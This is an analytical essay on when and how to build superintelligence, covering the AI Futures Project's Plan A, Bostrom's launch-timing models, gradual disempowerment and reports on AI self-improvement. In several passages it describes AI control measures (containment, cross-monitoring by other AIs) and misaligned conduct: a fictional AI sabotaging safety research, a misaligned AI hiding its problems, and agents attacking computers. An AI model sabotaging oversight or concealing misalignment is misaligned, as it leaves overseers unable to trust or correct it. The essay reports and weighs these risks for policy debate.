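Under Plan A, companies such as Anthropic and Alibaba keep training models up to a capability limit that both governments raise together. The governments stop raising it in the mid-2030s, when AIs are about as capable as the best human experts. Billions of these AIs then work on alignment in data centres that they cannot leave. The outside connections are so slow that copying a model's weights would take decades, and AIs from other companies and countries monitor them for suspicious behaviour. Alexander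 accepts that these precautions would not contain a superintelligence, which is why the governments pause before building one.

Under Plan A, people give AIs the final say over matters such as the use of nuclear weapons in about 2040, when they are very sure that the AIs are aligned. Human governments continue to make policy. Soon afterwards, the AIs develop superintelligence. The plan therefore postpones a decision that may be irreversible, in the hope that people will understand it better when they make it. If they have not solved alignment by then, they can extend the pause.

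### Openness and a way back

Besides allowing more time, the plan would make AI companies more open. In the interview with Rodriguez, Kokotajlo explains that companies would publish almost everything about how they train their models, including the values they try to give them. They would keep only the weights and their customers' conversations private. Outsiders could then check the safety research and make sure nobody was training AIs to be secretly loyal to a company or a president.

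Dozens of companies around the world would use the published research to catch up with the leaders. Kokotajlo thinks it would be terrible if a few chief executives, or one president, controlled armies of AI geniuses. In his scenario, AI becomes an ordinary product with many equivalent versions, which is roughly the opposite of how *AI 2027* ends.

He also wants to make the progress reversible. The world's computing power keeps growing during the slowdown, so if the deal collapsed after some years, the race would resume with perhaps 10 or 100 times as much and move even faster than before. The countries therefore agree that if the deal breaks down, the data centres built since it began will be destroyed. Under this arrangement, which the AI Futures Project calls "mutually assured compute destruction", each side can destroy the other's computers only by losing its own.

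Life would still change quickly during this slowdown. Economic growth would reach about 85% a year by 2032–33, and the countries would later limit their economies to one doubling per year. By 2036–37, only 8% of Americans would have jobs, and a "citizens' dividend" would support everyone else. Alexander argues that people would get a cure for cancer in 2035, much sooner than most enthusiasts for rapid AI development expect one. All of this depends on AI being as powerful as the project predicts. If it is not, the slowdown would delay more modest benefits without preventing a catastrophe.

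Kokotajlo and his co-authors put the probability of something like Plan A happening at 5% to 20%. Even if it did happen, Kokotajlo sees about a 15% chance of total catastrophe. He compares this to Russian roulette, where the chance of death is one in six, but he supports the plan because he thinks the alternatives are worse.

### Months or years

Amodei and the AI Futures Project both want to use extra time to solve alignment, but they disagree about how much is needed. Kokotajlo thinks a few months would almost certainly be too little. Since a misaligned AI could hide the problem, researchers cannot rely on quickly finding and fixing each failure. They might have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence and start again with a different design, and safer methods may take longer. He doubts that even a decade would be enough for human researchers alone, though it might be with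 the help of a billion trustworthy AIs thinking a hundred times as fast as people.

Whether China has to agree to a slowdown depends largely on how long it needs to last. Amodei would combine domestic rules with stricter controls on exports of chips and chip-making equipment to China, and would stop Chinese developers from using data centres abroad. American companies could then slow down for a while and still be ahead. Lifland answers that making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than America's lead, so the United States probably needs a deal with China.

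The two plans also differ on secrecy. Amodei wants companies to guard their algorithms and to prevent distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a rival's model. Under Plan A, companies would publish their algorithms. Secrecy makes sense in Amodei's plan because a lead gives a country time only while others cannot copy its work. Openness makes sense in Plan A because access to American research gives China a reason to accept a treaty. But a government that tries openness first cannot easily switch to secrecy, because nobody can make a published algorithm secret again.

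They are closer on the order of events. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He argues that slowing American progress would also slow Chinese progress, which largely depends on it. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to convince China that America was serious. If China still insisted on racing, he would have American companies resume, but as slowly as they could without losing. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

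Some supporters of a long slowdown hold views close to those of people who want to stop. *AI 2040* includes a stricter alternative called Plan S, and Lifland gives the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues as an example of it. In an online discussion with the AI Futures Project, one of the plan's authors said that Plan S "might even be better than Plan A".

### Too little, too self-interested or too hopeful

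Mowshowitz thinks Amodei assumes the most important point, that competent and fairly cautious companies can make AI safe. Amodei also defends Anthropic's position near the front of the race by saying that it starts a "race to the top", in which other companies copy its good practices. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of these practices attracted them, and says this nearly always makes those companies more interested. Mowshowitz likes this but replies that Anthropic also encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence, and that its standards are still far too low.

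A race to the top probably creates real incentives, but they favour inexpensive practices that job applicants and customers can see, not a long and expensive delay. Amodei more or less accepts this when he says that nobody should rely on self-regulation, because a single company that doesn't follow the others can endanger the public.

Others doubt his motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but points out that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slowdown. A waiting period that applied equally to every company would tend to preserve their current ranking, which benefits the leader. Amodei says people have often accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", or shaping regulation for its own benefit.

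He could fairly reply that his proposals would let the government stop Anthropic's own training runs and leave the company open to lawsuits even when it had followed the rules. Anyone who accepts Karpf's argument also has a good reason to want public officials to set the pace by law, rather than have companies set it by private agreement.

Amodei's version still needs Congress to pass such a law. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto any AI regulation, and that supporters of regulation probably would not have the votes to override the veto. Another professor thought Republicans might cooperate after seeing the results of inaction.

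Plan A has a harder political problem. It offers China access to American algorithms and time to catch up, and *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* argues that these are the concessions Washington is least likely to accept. If the deal instead preserved a large American lead, China would see it as an attempt to hold China back. Inspections can show whether a country is keeping its promises but can't settle who should be ahead. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement also asked why a government that believed in superintelligence would leave it to private companies rather than take them over.

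Kokotajlo told Axios that it is worth recommending what would be good, even to people who will probably not listen. Alexander adds that governments make big changes during crises and tend to choose from plans that already exist. This is a reasonable defence of publishing Plan A, but it does not answer the objection about what each country would accept. A serious accident might change what they would accept by making both governments more afraid of AI than of each other.

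Another objection is that somebody might discover an algorithm so efficient that it could produce superintelligence on ordinary hardware. Limits on data centres would then be useless, and publishing all AI research would make the discovery easier to copy. A critic in the online discussion proposed stopping researchers from sharing such ideas. A co-author replied that this would also make it harder for the public to judge the risks, but was open to it if governments were willing and could limit the harm. Plan A tries to slow improvements in algorithms and relies more on adding computing power, but if a breakthrough came anyway, the plan's openness could be a serious mistake.

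Plan A also does not explain how the two governments would decide what to allow. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* praises its openness but calls it only half a deal, because it gives a lot of detail about making computing power visible and almost none about making decisions. If American experts thought a proposed model was safe and Chinese experts did not, inspectors could confirm that nobody had trained it yet, but someone would still have to settle the disagreement. Amodei's law would face a similar problem within one country. He wants a clear administrative process to prevent arbitrary decisions, but Lifland replies that disputed judgements are unavoidable with the present science of risk assessment. Lifland would still give the government the final say, because he trusts companies even less to weigh the risks of their own work.

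## The case for building superintelligence soon

About 170,000 people die every day, so at today's rate some 620 million would die during a ten-year delay like the one in Plan A. People who want superintelligence soon think it could prevent many of these deaths. They also doubt that rivals would wait, and they fear that a halt might never end. De Garis's Cosmists want to build artilects because they see it as humanity's destiny, but someone could accept the argument about deaths simply because they want to go on living.

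Some supporters of pacing feel the same urgency. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has made the most careful case for hurrying, which surprised many readers because his earlier work did much to spread the idea that AI could cause human extinction. He still takes that danger seriously in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). But in reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he says one could equally claim that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", since everyone now alive will otherwise die of something else. Critics often compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette, but Bostrom compares it to risky heart surgery on a patient who will die without the operation.

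He considers only the interests of people alive today. This is a strict form of the person-affecting view, which judges an act by its effects on people who exist or will exist regardless of the act.

### Where the 97% comes from

Bostrom starts with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Let *p* be the chance that the launch kills everyone, *L*₀ the average remaining life expectancy without superintelligence, and *L*₁ the life expectancy after a successful launch. A failed launch leaves people no more years at all, so launching gives an average of (1 − *p*) × *L*₁. It raises life expectancy if

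(1 − *p*) × *L*₁ > *L*₀, or in other words *p* < 1 − *L*₀/*L*₁.

He uses 40 years for *L*₀, which is roughly global life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). For *L*₁ he assumes that superintelligence could stop people from aging, giving everyone the death rate of a healthy person in their early twenties, about 0.07% a year. At that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average. The threshold is then 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

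If the risk that everyone dies immediately is 96%, for example, launching still gives an average of 0.04 × 1,400 = 56 more years of life, compared with 40 without superintelligence. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom said it would be highly misleading to call such a risk acceptable. The threshold only marks the point at which launching stops raising average life expectancy, and it depends on how much medicine can extend life. If superintelligence added just 20 years to people's lives, the threshold would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%.

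### When to launch

People could also wait while researchers make AI safer. In Bostrom's next model, the risk falls by a fixed proportion each year, and he calculates the launch date that gives the longest expected life.

Suppose launching now carries a 20% risk of failure, and safety research cuts that risk by a tenth each year. Waiting one year lowers the risk to 18%, so the chance of success rises from 80% to 82%, a relative gain of 2.5%. But if people have 40 years left on average, about 2.5% of them die during that year in the model, which roughly cancels the gain. At a risk of 50%, waiting a year raises the chance of success from 50% to 55%, a relative gain of 10%, so waiting is well worth it. At 5%, waiting a year removes only half a percentage point of risk, so it is better to launch at once.

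The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

*p* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*),

where *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), *m*₁ is the rate afterwards (1/1,400), and *r* is the rate at which the risk falls. When safety research removes a tenth of the risk each year, this comes to about 19%.

The best wait is longest when safety research makes fairly slow progress. If the risk starts at 80%, the best wait is about 14 years whether research cuts the risk by 1% or by 10% a year. It is under two years if research cuts the risk by 90% a year, because most of the risk is soon gone. If research achieves nothing, people should launch immediately.

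Bostrom's model overstates how many people would die during a short wait. Its death rate of 2.5% a year amounts to about 560,000 deaths a day, more than three times the real number, because it spreads deaths evenly over time when most actually come in old age. At the real rate of about 0.8% a year, far fewer people would die during the wait, and the same reasoning would favor waiting until the risk was below 10%. Starting from a 20% risk, that would take most of a decade, compared with Bostrom's figure of eight months.

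Bostrom then adds other considerations one at a time. These are the best waits when safety research cuts the risk by a tenth each year:

| What the model counts | Risk starts at 5% | Risk starts at 20% | Risk starts at 50% | Risk starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Plus a 3% discount rate | None | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
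| Plus life twice as good after launch | None | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Plus risk aversion | None | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting means caring less about years that are further away. At a 3% rate, 1,400 years count as about 33 and 40 years as about 18, so the threshold for launching now rather than never drops from 97% to 44%. The 97% figure depends on very long lifespans, which matter much less to anyone who discounts the future even slightly.

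The prospect of a better life after superintelligence is launched makes people more willing to launch it sooner, but only up to a point. Once that future is attractive enough, their preferred date depends mainly on their chance of reaching it, and making it a thousand times better hardly changes the date.

Risk aversion counts against building soon. Few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately, which suggests that they value the next few decades of life more than later ones. Bostrom uses a typical degree of risk aversion from health economics, which is rather mild. Someone with that much would accept a coin flip between immediate death and a remaining life about 2.6 times as valuable, after discounting.

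The starting risk matters more than any of these adjustments, and experts disagree about it. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving believes there is about a 50% chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI (Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*). *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith (2026)) quotes a post in which Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. Both figures allow for safety work that people have yet to do, so neither is quite the *p* in the model. If they are used as *p* anyway, a 50% risk means waiting more than eight years on the last line of the table, and a 10% risk means launching at once.

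### Old and young

The best launch date also varies from person to person. In the simplest timing model, someone who expects to live another ten years should accept a launch once the risk falls to about 48%, while someone with 60 years left should wait until it falls to 13%. People who are sick, poor or miserable also have less to lose and more to gain from a launch.

Many ethical theories give extra weight to the worst off. Bostrom thinks this would make the best date for building superintelligence earlier, because many of the worst off need help soon.

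Bostrom considers an opposing view, on which a person who has reached about 70 has had a full life and gains little from more years. This view would favour the young, and therefore waiting. He replies that extra years seem less valuable in old age mainly because old people are often ill and lonely, which superintelligence might change. Even now, many old people value their remaining time highly. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

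### Fast to AGI, then a pause

The models described so far assume that people could launch AGI today and that safety research proceeds at a steady pace. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI exists but before anyone deploys it widely. Researchers could then test the real system under controlled conditions and use it to help with their work. After a year or so, they would have solved the easier problems and progress would slow.

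In one of his examples, AGI is five years away. The risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year until AGI arrives. It then falls at a yearly rate of 70% for about four months and 25% for the following year, before returning to 5%. The best pause lasts 1.3 years, until the faster decline ends, and leaves a risk of about 20% at launch.

If people could also speed up the first stage, the best plan would be to build AGI immediately and still pause for 1.3 years, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The risk at launch would be about 26%, because they would have skipped five years of safety research, but they would launch five years sooner.

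He also considers a case where nobody knows the starting risk and researchers can run imperfect tests during the pause. He concludes that people should then launch early if the system keeps passing and late if it keeps failing. In the same example, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%.

All this depends on AGI helping safety researchers rather than working against them. Scher and colleagues worry that an AI good enough to help much with alignment may already be dangerous, and in *AI 2027* Agent-4 sabotages the research it is supposed to be doing. If a real AGI did that, safety research in the months after its arrival would produce a lot of false reassurance.

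Developers may also not have time for the pause. Bostrom admits that it is unclear which company is ahead and that any lead is only a few months. If a company races to AGI and then stops for 1.3 years, its competitors will probably overtake it. The plan therefore requires rivals to reach an agreement at the last moment, after a race that has given them good reason to distrust each other.

### Counting future generations

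Bostrom cites an earlier model with a different purpose, to find the launch date that gives humanity the best chance of surviving. Let *h* be the yearly chance that something else, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, wipes out humanity first. If *S* is the chance that humanity lasts until the launch, its overall chance of success is *S* × (1 − *p*).

Each year of waiting lowers *S* by a fraction *h*, but it also lowers *p*. The two effects balance when

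*p* = *h* / (*h* + *r*).

If *h* is 0.1% a year and safety research cuts the risk of launching by a tenth each year, people should launch only when that risk is down to about 1%. If the risk starts at 20%, they would wait about 29 years.

The formula is almost the same as Bostrom's, and nearly all of the difference between 1% and 19% comes from what counts as the danger of waiting. Bostrom's calculation for an individual uses the risk of dying before the launch, which he puts at 2.5% a year, while the calculation for humanity uses the risk of extinction, which is set 25 times lower. A person who dies before the launch loses the benefits of superintelligence forever, but humanity can still build it later.

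Even under the impartial model, a permanent ban isn't the best choice. If waiting carries some danger every year, disaster will eventually happen, so at some point humanity should accept the risk of building superintelligence. But the model gives no weight to the hundreds of millions of deaths that would occur during the wait. Most people presumably care about both those deaths and humanity's survival, and would want to launch earlier than the model implies but later than if only those deaths mattered.

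One reader of Bostrom's paper calculated how a modest concern for future generations would affect when to launch superintelligence. If the risk starts at 20% and safety research cuts it by a tenth each year, launching after eight months gives people alive today an average of 1,120 more years of life. If they gave up 10% of that for future generations, they could wait 11 years and still expect about 1,008. The risk of extinction at launch would fall from about 19% to about 6%. It is hard to think of a smaller sacrifice that would do as much to protect everyone who might ever live, so Bostrom's early dates are justified only if people give future generations almost no weight.

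### Whose preferences?

Bostrom replied to his critics that he sees the person-affecting view as only one part of a more complicated ethical view, and that he wanted to know what that part implies. He added that governments come closer to serving existing citizens than to serving everyone who might exist over future eons. A critic answered that governments plan for the centuries that nuclear waste will stay dangerous, and that almost any politician would call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile, even if nobody now alive suffered from it.

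The AI researcher Jan Kulveit objected that living people want more than long and pleasant lives. They also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom replied that people love their parents as well as their children, so concern for relatives gives reasons both to hurry and to wait, and these might roughly cancel out. This is a fair answer about relatives, but no similar reason to hurry offsets the wish for humanity to continue.

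Another objection starts from a footnote in which Bostrom says that *p* can also stand for the expected share of people who die. The first model then gives the same score to a 97% chance that everyone dies and to the certain death of 97% of people, with very long lives for the rest. Most people would find the second option monstrous, yet anyone who cares at all about the future should prefer it to the first, because the survivors could have descendants. Bostrom replied that the second option has much more unequal results, and that killing people at random may be morally different from letting technology advance. Both points are reasonable, but the model includes neither, which suggests that life expectancy alone is a poor guide to risks this large.

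In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström complains that Bostrom "says not a word" about consent. He thinks nobody should build superintelligence unless a solid majority of the world's people agree to it. He also calls Bostrom's focus on existing people a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom publish a case for rushing and then say he was only exploring one ethical view.

Bostrom answers that a patient makes the final decision about surgery but can still use an analysis of the risks, and that his own analysis doesn't depend on who ought to decide about AI. This addresses the complaint about his paper but not the weakness in his analogy. A heart patient agrees to risk one life, while whoever launches superintelligence would risk the lives of eight billion people. The Future of Life Institute's poll suggests that many of them would refuse.

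### Who gets the 1,400 years?

Bostrom assumes in his models that everyone who survives gets the full benefit. If only one person in ten received the life-extending treatment, the 97% threshold would fall to 77%, and if only one in a hundred did, it would fall to 25%. He accepts that some countries and individuals might gain more than others but leaves the question aside. He also treats death as the worst outcome. One commenter pointed out that superintelligence could instead leave most people in permanent servitude to whoever controls it, much like MacAskill and Moorhouse's dictator with an automated army.

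Readers also asked why Bostrom had chosen 1,400 years rather than a million. He agreed that the number was somewhat arbitrary and said, correctly, that the later models don't depend on it much. With a 3% discount rate, even a billion years of life raises the threshold for launching now rather than never only from 44% to about 45%. But if superintelligence added only 20 years, the threshold with discounting would fall to 15%.

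A more serious problem is that medicine developed without AGI might extend people's lives. Bostrom accepts that good anti-aging medicine of this kind could justify waiting as long as 50 years, since most people would live to see the launch anyway. He thinks big reductions in death rates are unlikely soon, partly because clinical trials are slow. But as one critic noted, he never estimates how likely such medicine is, even though it could change how long we should wait by decades. If Aguirre is right that narrow AI tools can deliver most of the cures, much of the reason to hurry disappears.

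### A halt that never ends

Bostrom also worries that a temporary pause could become permanent. People might behave like a swimmer who means to get into cold water but keeps deciding to wait a little longer. Each new group of people in charge might also be fairly young and healthy, with good personal reasons to wait a few more decades. He thinks competition would normally prevent this, but not under an international body strong enough to stop development everywhere.

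The LessWrong post *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, November 2026) gives an economic version of the argument. It attributes AI progress mainly to steady improvement in computer chips and rapid growth in investment. Investment depends on momentum and the mood of the markets, so a pause would probably frighten investors away and be hard to reverse. AI would then improve only as fast as chips do.

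This could well happen, but it would be a long delay rather than a permanent end. Investors abandoned AI in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s, and both times they came back. Companies could also keep selling their existing models during a pause, so investors would still see what the technology is worth. Bostrom also fears that chips and algorithms would keep improving during a pause and cause an explosive race when it ended. That race would need eager investors, so a single pause is unlikely to go wrong in both ways.

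The researcher Katja Grace thinks the risk of never restarting AI development after a pause is low. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), she compares people who worry about this to someone who is on fire but doesn't want to be put out in case they can never get warm again. She argues that if superintelligence is so wonderful, people are unlikely to forget about it.

In Bostrom's own model, if the starting risk is 50% and safety research cuts it by a tenth each year, launching now gives an average of 700 more years of life, and launching after a ten-year pause gives about 909. If the pause never ends, the average is 40. The pause is therefore the better choice unless the chance of its becoming permanent is above roughly 24%. With a starting risk of 20%, the best time to launch in the model is well before ten years have passed, so the chance of permanence hardly matters. The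 possibility that a pause becomes permanent is a good reason to write an end date or a review into any treaty, but it is probably not a good enough reason for someone who thinks the starting risk is high to refuse one.

### Rivals who will not wait

Supporters of building soon also argue that someone else will build superintelligence if they don't. Amodei, who wants to slow down, agrees that refusing to build it at all might leave AI "in the hands of authoritarian powers". One version of the argument holds even if the risk of catastrophe is very high. Who builds superintelligence makes no difference if it kills everyone, but if it doesn't, the first country to build it may dominate the world, so each country should try to be first.

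The flaw is that racing can make a catastrophe more likely. Suppose two equally matched countries have a 40% chance of causing human extinction if they race, but a 20% chance if one drops out and the other can take its time. Let a future under a country's own AI be worth 1, extinction 0, and a future under its rival's AI *v*, somewhere in between. Racing is worth 0.6 × (1 + *v*)/2 and dropping out is worth 0.8 × *v*, so racing is better only if *v* is below 0.6. An American should therefore favor racing if they think life under Chinese AI would be almost as bad as extinction, but not if they think it would be merely unpleasant. If both countries slowed down and kept an equal chance of winning, each would get 0.8 × (1 + *v*)/2, which is better than racing for any such *v*.

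Fear also makes governments accept more risk than humanity should. The formula *p* = *h* / (*h* + *r*) applies to a single country if *h* is the yearly chance that its enemies destroy it. A government that puts this chance at 1% would accept a risk of about 9% to launch, while humanity should accept only 1%.

Bostrom is fairly attracted to the idea of a leading developer using up its lead on a pause, because the pause would end automatically when a competitor caught up. National and international bans worry him more. A national ban that exempted the armed forces could push AI research into secret military projects, and a strictly enforced global ban could lead towards totalitarianism. But if the United States and China were level in AI development, he thinks they might agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed time, with inspectors checking that their biggest data centres were idle.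 Smith argues that people who worry about AI need to frighten China too. A government that sees little danger in superintelligence has no reason to switch off its data centres just when it might win.

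## The case that there is no single decision point

Bostrom's models have a launch date, and most of his critics argue about when it should be. Others doubt there will be one. Some expect AI to spread slowly enough for people to control it through ordinary decisions in firms, hospitals and courts. Some fear that people will gradually lose their influence without ever deciding to give it up. Still others think competition has already settled the outcome, so nobody really has a choice.

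### Control through ordinary decisions

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor, a doctoral candidate there, made the hopeful case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity and the internet, which changed most of the economy but took decades to do it.

"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes inventing a method, turning it into products, and getting people and organisations to use those products well. Faster invention does little to speed up the later steps. Nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity had barely raised measured productivity. Factory owners gained little until they rebuilt their factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

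Testing is also slow when mistakes can do serious harm. The program AlphaZero became better at chess than any person after only hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software allowed more driving and more driving produced better data. But this took over two decades because nobody could safely let bad software drive millions of miles.

On this view, people control AI through many small decisions about what each system may do. A bank can give an AI agent access only to the records it needs, make its actions reversible, and install a circuit breaker that stops it when something looks wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more jobs to consist of this kind of supervision. They also think the market often rewards caution. Waymo, the most careful of the big self-driving companies, leads the industry, while Cruise lost its licence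 and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They admit that the market did not reward caution in social media, because social harms are hard to trace to a particular product and regulators were slow to act.

If this view is right, Kaplan's question about letting AI train itself matters much less than he thinks. Self-training might produce better methods, but most of the benefits and harms would still come from how people used them.

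The argument is weaker for dangers that don't depend on wide adoption. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 does its damage from inside the company that built it, so it is dangerous even if hospitals and courts never adopt it. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that criminals can do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI. The same is true of a misaligned AI with an internet connection. Kapoor and Narayanan answer that a system would have to prove reliable in minor jobs before anyone trusted it with important ones, but nobody had entrusted the agents in the Hugging Face incident with the computers they attacked.

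*AI as Normal Technology* also leaves out military AI, which is a big omission because a dictator with an automated army is one of the clearest examples of lock-in. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of the paper's claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can control it without aligning it.

### How the argument has held up in 2026

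In July, Narayanan (2026) said in *What will be left for us to work on?* that the framework was still correct "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement breaks the pattern. His team had found that AI agents became much more accurate over about two years, but their reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. An agent that is right 70% of the time might always succeed at the same 70% of tasks, in which case a firm can give it only those. But if it might fail at any task, unpredictably, 30% of the time, it is nearly useless for unattended work.

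Software engineers have adopted AI faster than almost anyone, and Narayanan sees little sign that it is replacing them. Writing and debugging code was only about a third of the job. The rest is deciding what to build, and then testing, installing and answering for it. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, shows how much this matters. If AI does a share *a* of the work *s* times as fast, the whole job gets faster by a factor of

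1 / ((1 − *a*) + *a*/*s*).

If coding is a third of the work and AI does it ten times as fast, the whole job goes only 1.43 times as fast. Even if coding took no time at all, the job would go only 1.5 times as fast.

Narayanan also objects to treating recursive self-improvement, humanlike AI, economically transformative AI and superintelligence as one milestone. A laboratory could automate its research and still have to wait 10 or 15 years for the clinical trials of a new drug. Conversely, he thinks today's models could transform the economy over a couple of decades even if they never improved.

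By November the two had started a research organisation with their colleague Rishi Bommasani. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they plan to test regularly whether AI can do open-ended research. In their first tests, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers that AI agents wrote. Those results date from July or earlier, so they may not be a good guide to current models. But the case for slow diffusion doesn't depend on AI being bad at research.

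### Losing influence without choosing to

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could permanently lose control of their future through ordinary decisions, without a sudden takeover or a single breakthrough in AI. They reason that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because they need people to keep them running, and that AI could remove that need.

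In the economy, a firm replaces some workers with AI because AI is cheaper, and its competitors have to do the same. Wages make up a smaller share of income, so workers have less to spend and firms have less reason to make what workers want. More output goes to whoever owns the AI, or into building more of it. Workers also lose the ability to strike, and eventually people might be unable to outbid AI businesses for land and energy.

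Culture changes as AI writes more of what people read and becomes the adviser or companion they talk to. Until now, a story, fashion or ideology could last only if people kept passing it on, so those that lasted tended somewhat to suit people, or at least not to destroy them. Ideas that AI systems create and pass to each other can last without suiting people, and they could change faster than people can judge them.

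The state needs citizens to pay taxes, serve as soldiers and staff its offices, which is one reason governments listen to them. Some governments funded by oil revenue already rule without much consent from their citizens. If most tax came from AI companies, and AI did the work of officials and police, a government would have less to fear from ignoring its voters. Elections might continue, but people would have little power to defend the results.

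People normally use one of these systems to correct another. They vote to restrain companies, or protest when a government fails them. In the *Gradual Disempowerment* scenario, this stops working because all three systems change together. Rich AI companies lobby the state, which depends on their taxes, and a culture full of AI makes the arrangement seem natural. Each step might be sensible for whoever takes it, and the AI might do exactly what its users ask.

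*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the mechanisms in scenarios like this one, and points out that these scenarios assume AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. This assumption seems doubtful. One version of the scenario ends with people unable to afford basic necessities, and they would surely vote or riot against AI long before that. Retired people do no paid work, yet in many democracies they have good pensions because they vote. But retirees live in countries that still depend on workers, many of whom are their children. Nobody has seen how a democracy behaves when it needs hardly any of its citizens' labour. The danger seems greatest in countries where elections already count for little.

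Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with *Gradual Disempowerment* mainly about whether competition lets people stay in charge. They think badly supervised AI makes too many mistakes to be profitable, so firms will keep human supervisors. But they also say that if people had to approve every action, either they would approve without really checking or their firm would lose out to a less safe competitor. *Gradual Disempowerment* more or less extends this worry to lighter kinds of supervision. Which view is right probably depends on whether human supervisors keep catching mistakes that AI supervisors miss.

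### Has competition already decided?

In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes a conversation with someone who builds AI at a large laboratory. The developer did not want an AI to rule humanity, but expected it to happen after superintelligence arrived, "which we cannot stop at this point". De Garis's Cosmists say much the same. Both views are forms of technological determinism, which holds that technology follows its own course and society has to adapt.

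The best argument that there is no single decision point starts from competition. Advanced AI offers large commercial and military advantages, and many organisations know roughly how to build it. A company that holds back loses customers, investors and staff to companies that don't, and a country that holds back loses power. So the organisations that shape AI will be the ones that kept building it, whatever their leaders would have preferred. If one company appointed a more cautious chief executive, the only lasting effect would be that another company took the lead. Discoveries and inventions often don't depend on one person. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace discovered natural selection independently, and lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray went to the patent office about the telephone on the same day. If the same is true of advanced AI, no single decision about it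 would pass Capoccia and Kelemen's test for a critical juncture.

The argument is stronger when there are more developers. Suppose each one has a 90% chance of holding back for good, whatever the others do. The chance that all of them hold back is 73% with three developers, 35% with ten, and less than 1% with fifty. Only a few companies can train the most advanced models now, so the outcome is less fixed than it would be if training became cheap. A law or treaty would also change the calculation, because developers would no longer be deciding separately.

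Competition doesn't always push a technology forward. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power stations. Accidents at a power station harm the people nearby, and in many countries the public reaction severely limited the industry.

Even if someone is bound to build advanced AI, what kind they build may still be open. In *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, Unger and Narayanan (2026) call for researchers to develop agents that show their sources, assumptions and intermediate steps, so that people can work alongside them. They imagine a world in which programmers never shared their source code and AI learned to produce finished software that nobody could read. Programmers in that world could not check or change the AI's work, and it would replace them instead of helping them. This did not happen, largely because many programmers had chosen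 to publish their code.

Ancient philosophers called a similar mistake the "idle argument". According to this argument, a sick man who is fated to recover needn't call a doctor. But calling the doctor may be how he recovers. Likewise, if people keep building superintelligence because they think nobody can stop it, their work is part of the reason nobody can.

### When does self-improvement begin?

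Kaplan describes letting AI train itself as a decision that people will make at a particular time. The leading companies' accounts of their own work suggest that this kind of training may not have a clear beginning.

In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal measure of capability had risen steadily. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, beat the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. But in an interview published on 29 November and covered by The News International, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains.

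These statements don't necessarily conflict. Kavukcuoglu was talking about AI helping to build its successors, which can happen with people involved at every stage. AI research may also be getting harder, in which case the laboratory could need a lot of help from AI just to keep its old pace.

Anthropic's progress does seem to have sped up. METR estimates that its pace doubled and that AI help with code accounts for 80% of the increase. If so, progress without AI would have been 1.2 times as fast as before, and the help multiplied the pace by 2/1.2, or about 1.7, which is equivalent to saving 40% of the time that research takes. But if coding is a third of the job, Amdahl's law limits the speedup to a factor of 1.5. Either coding is a bigger part of AI research, or the estimate is too high. Salvaggio notes that METR called the estimate substantially uncertain, that Anthropic had commissioned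 the report, and that Anthropic removed the most useful evidence from the published version in case it helped competitors.

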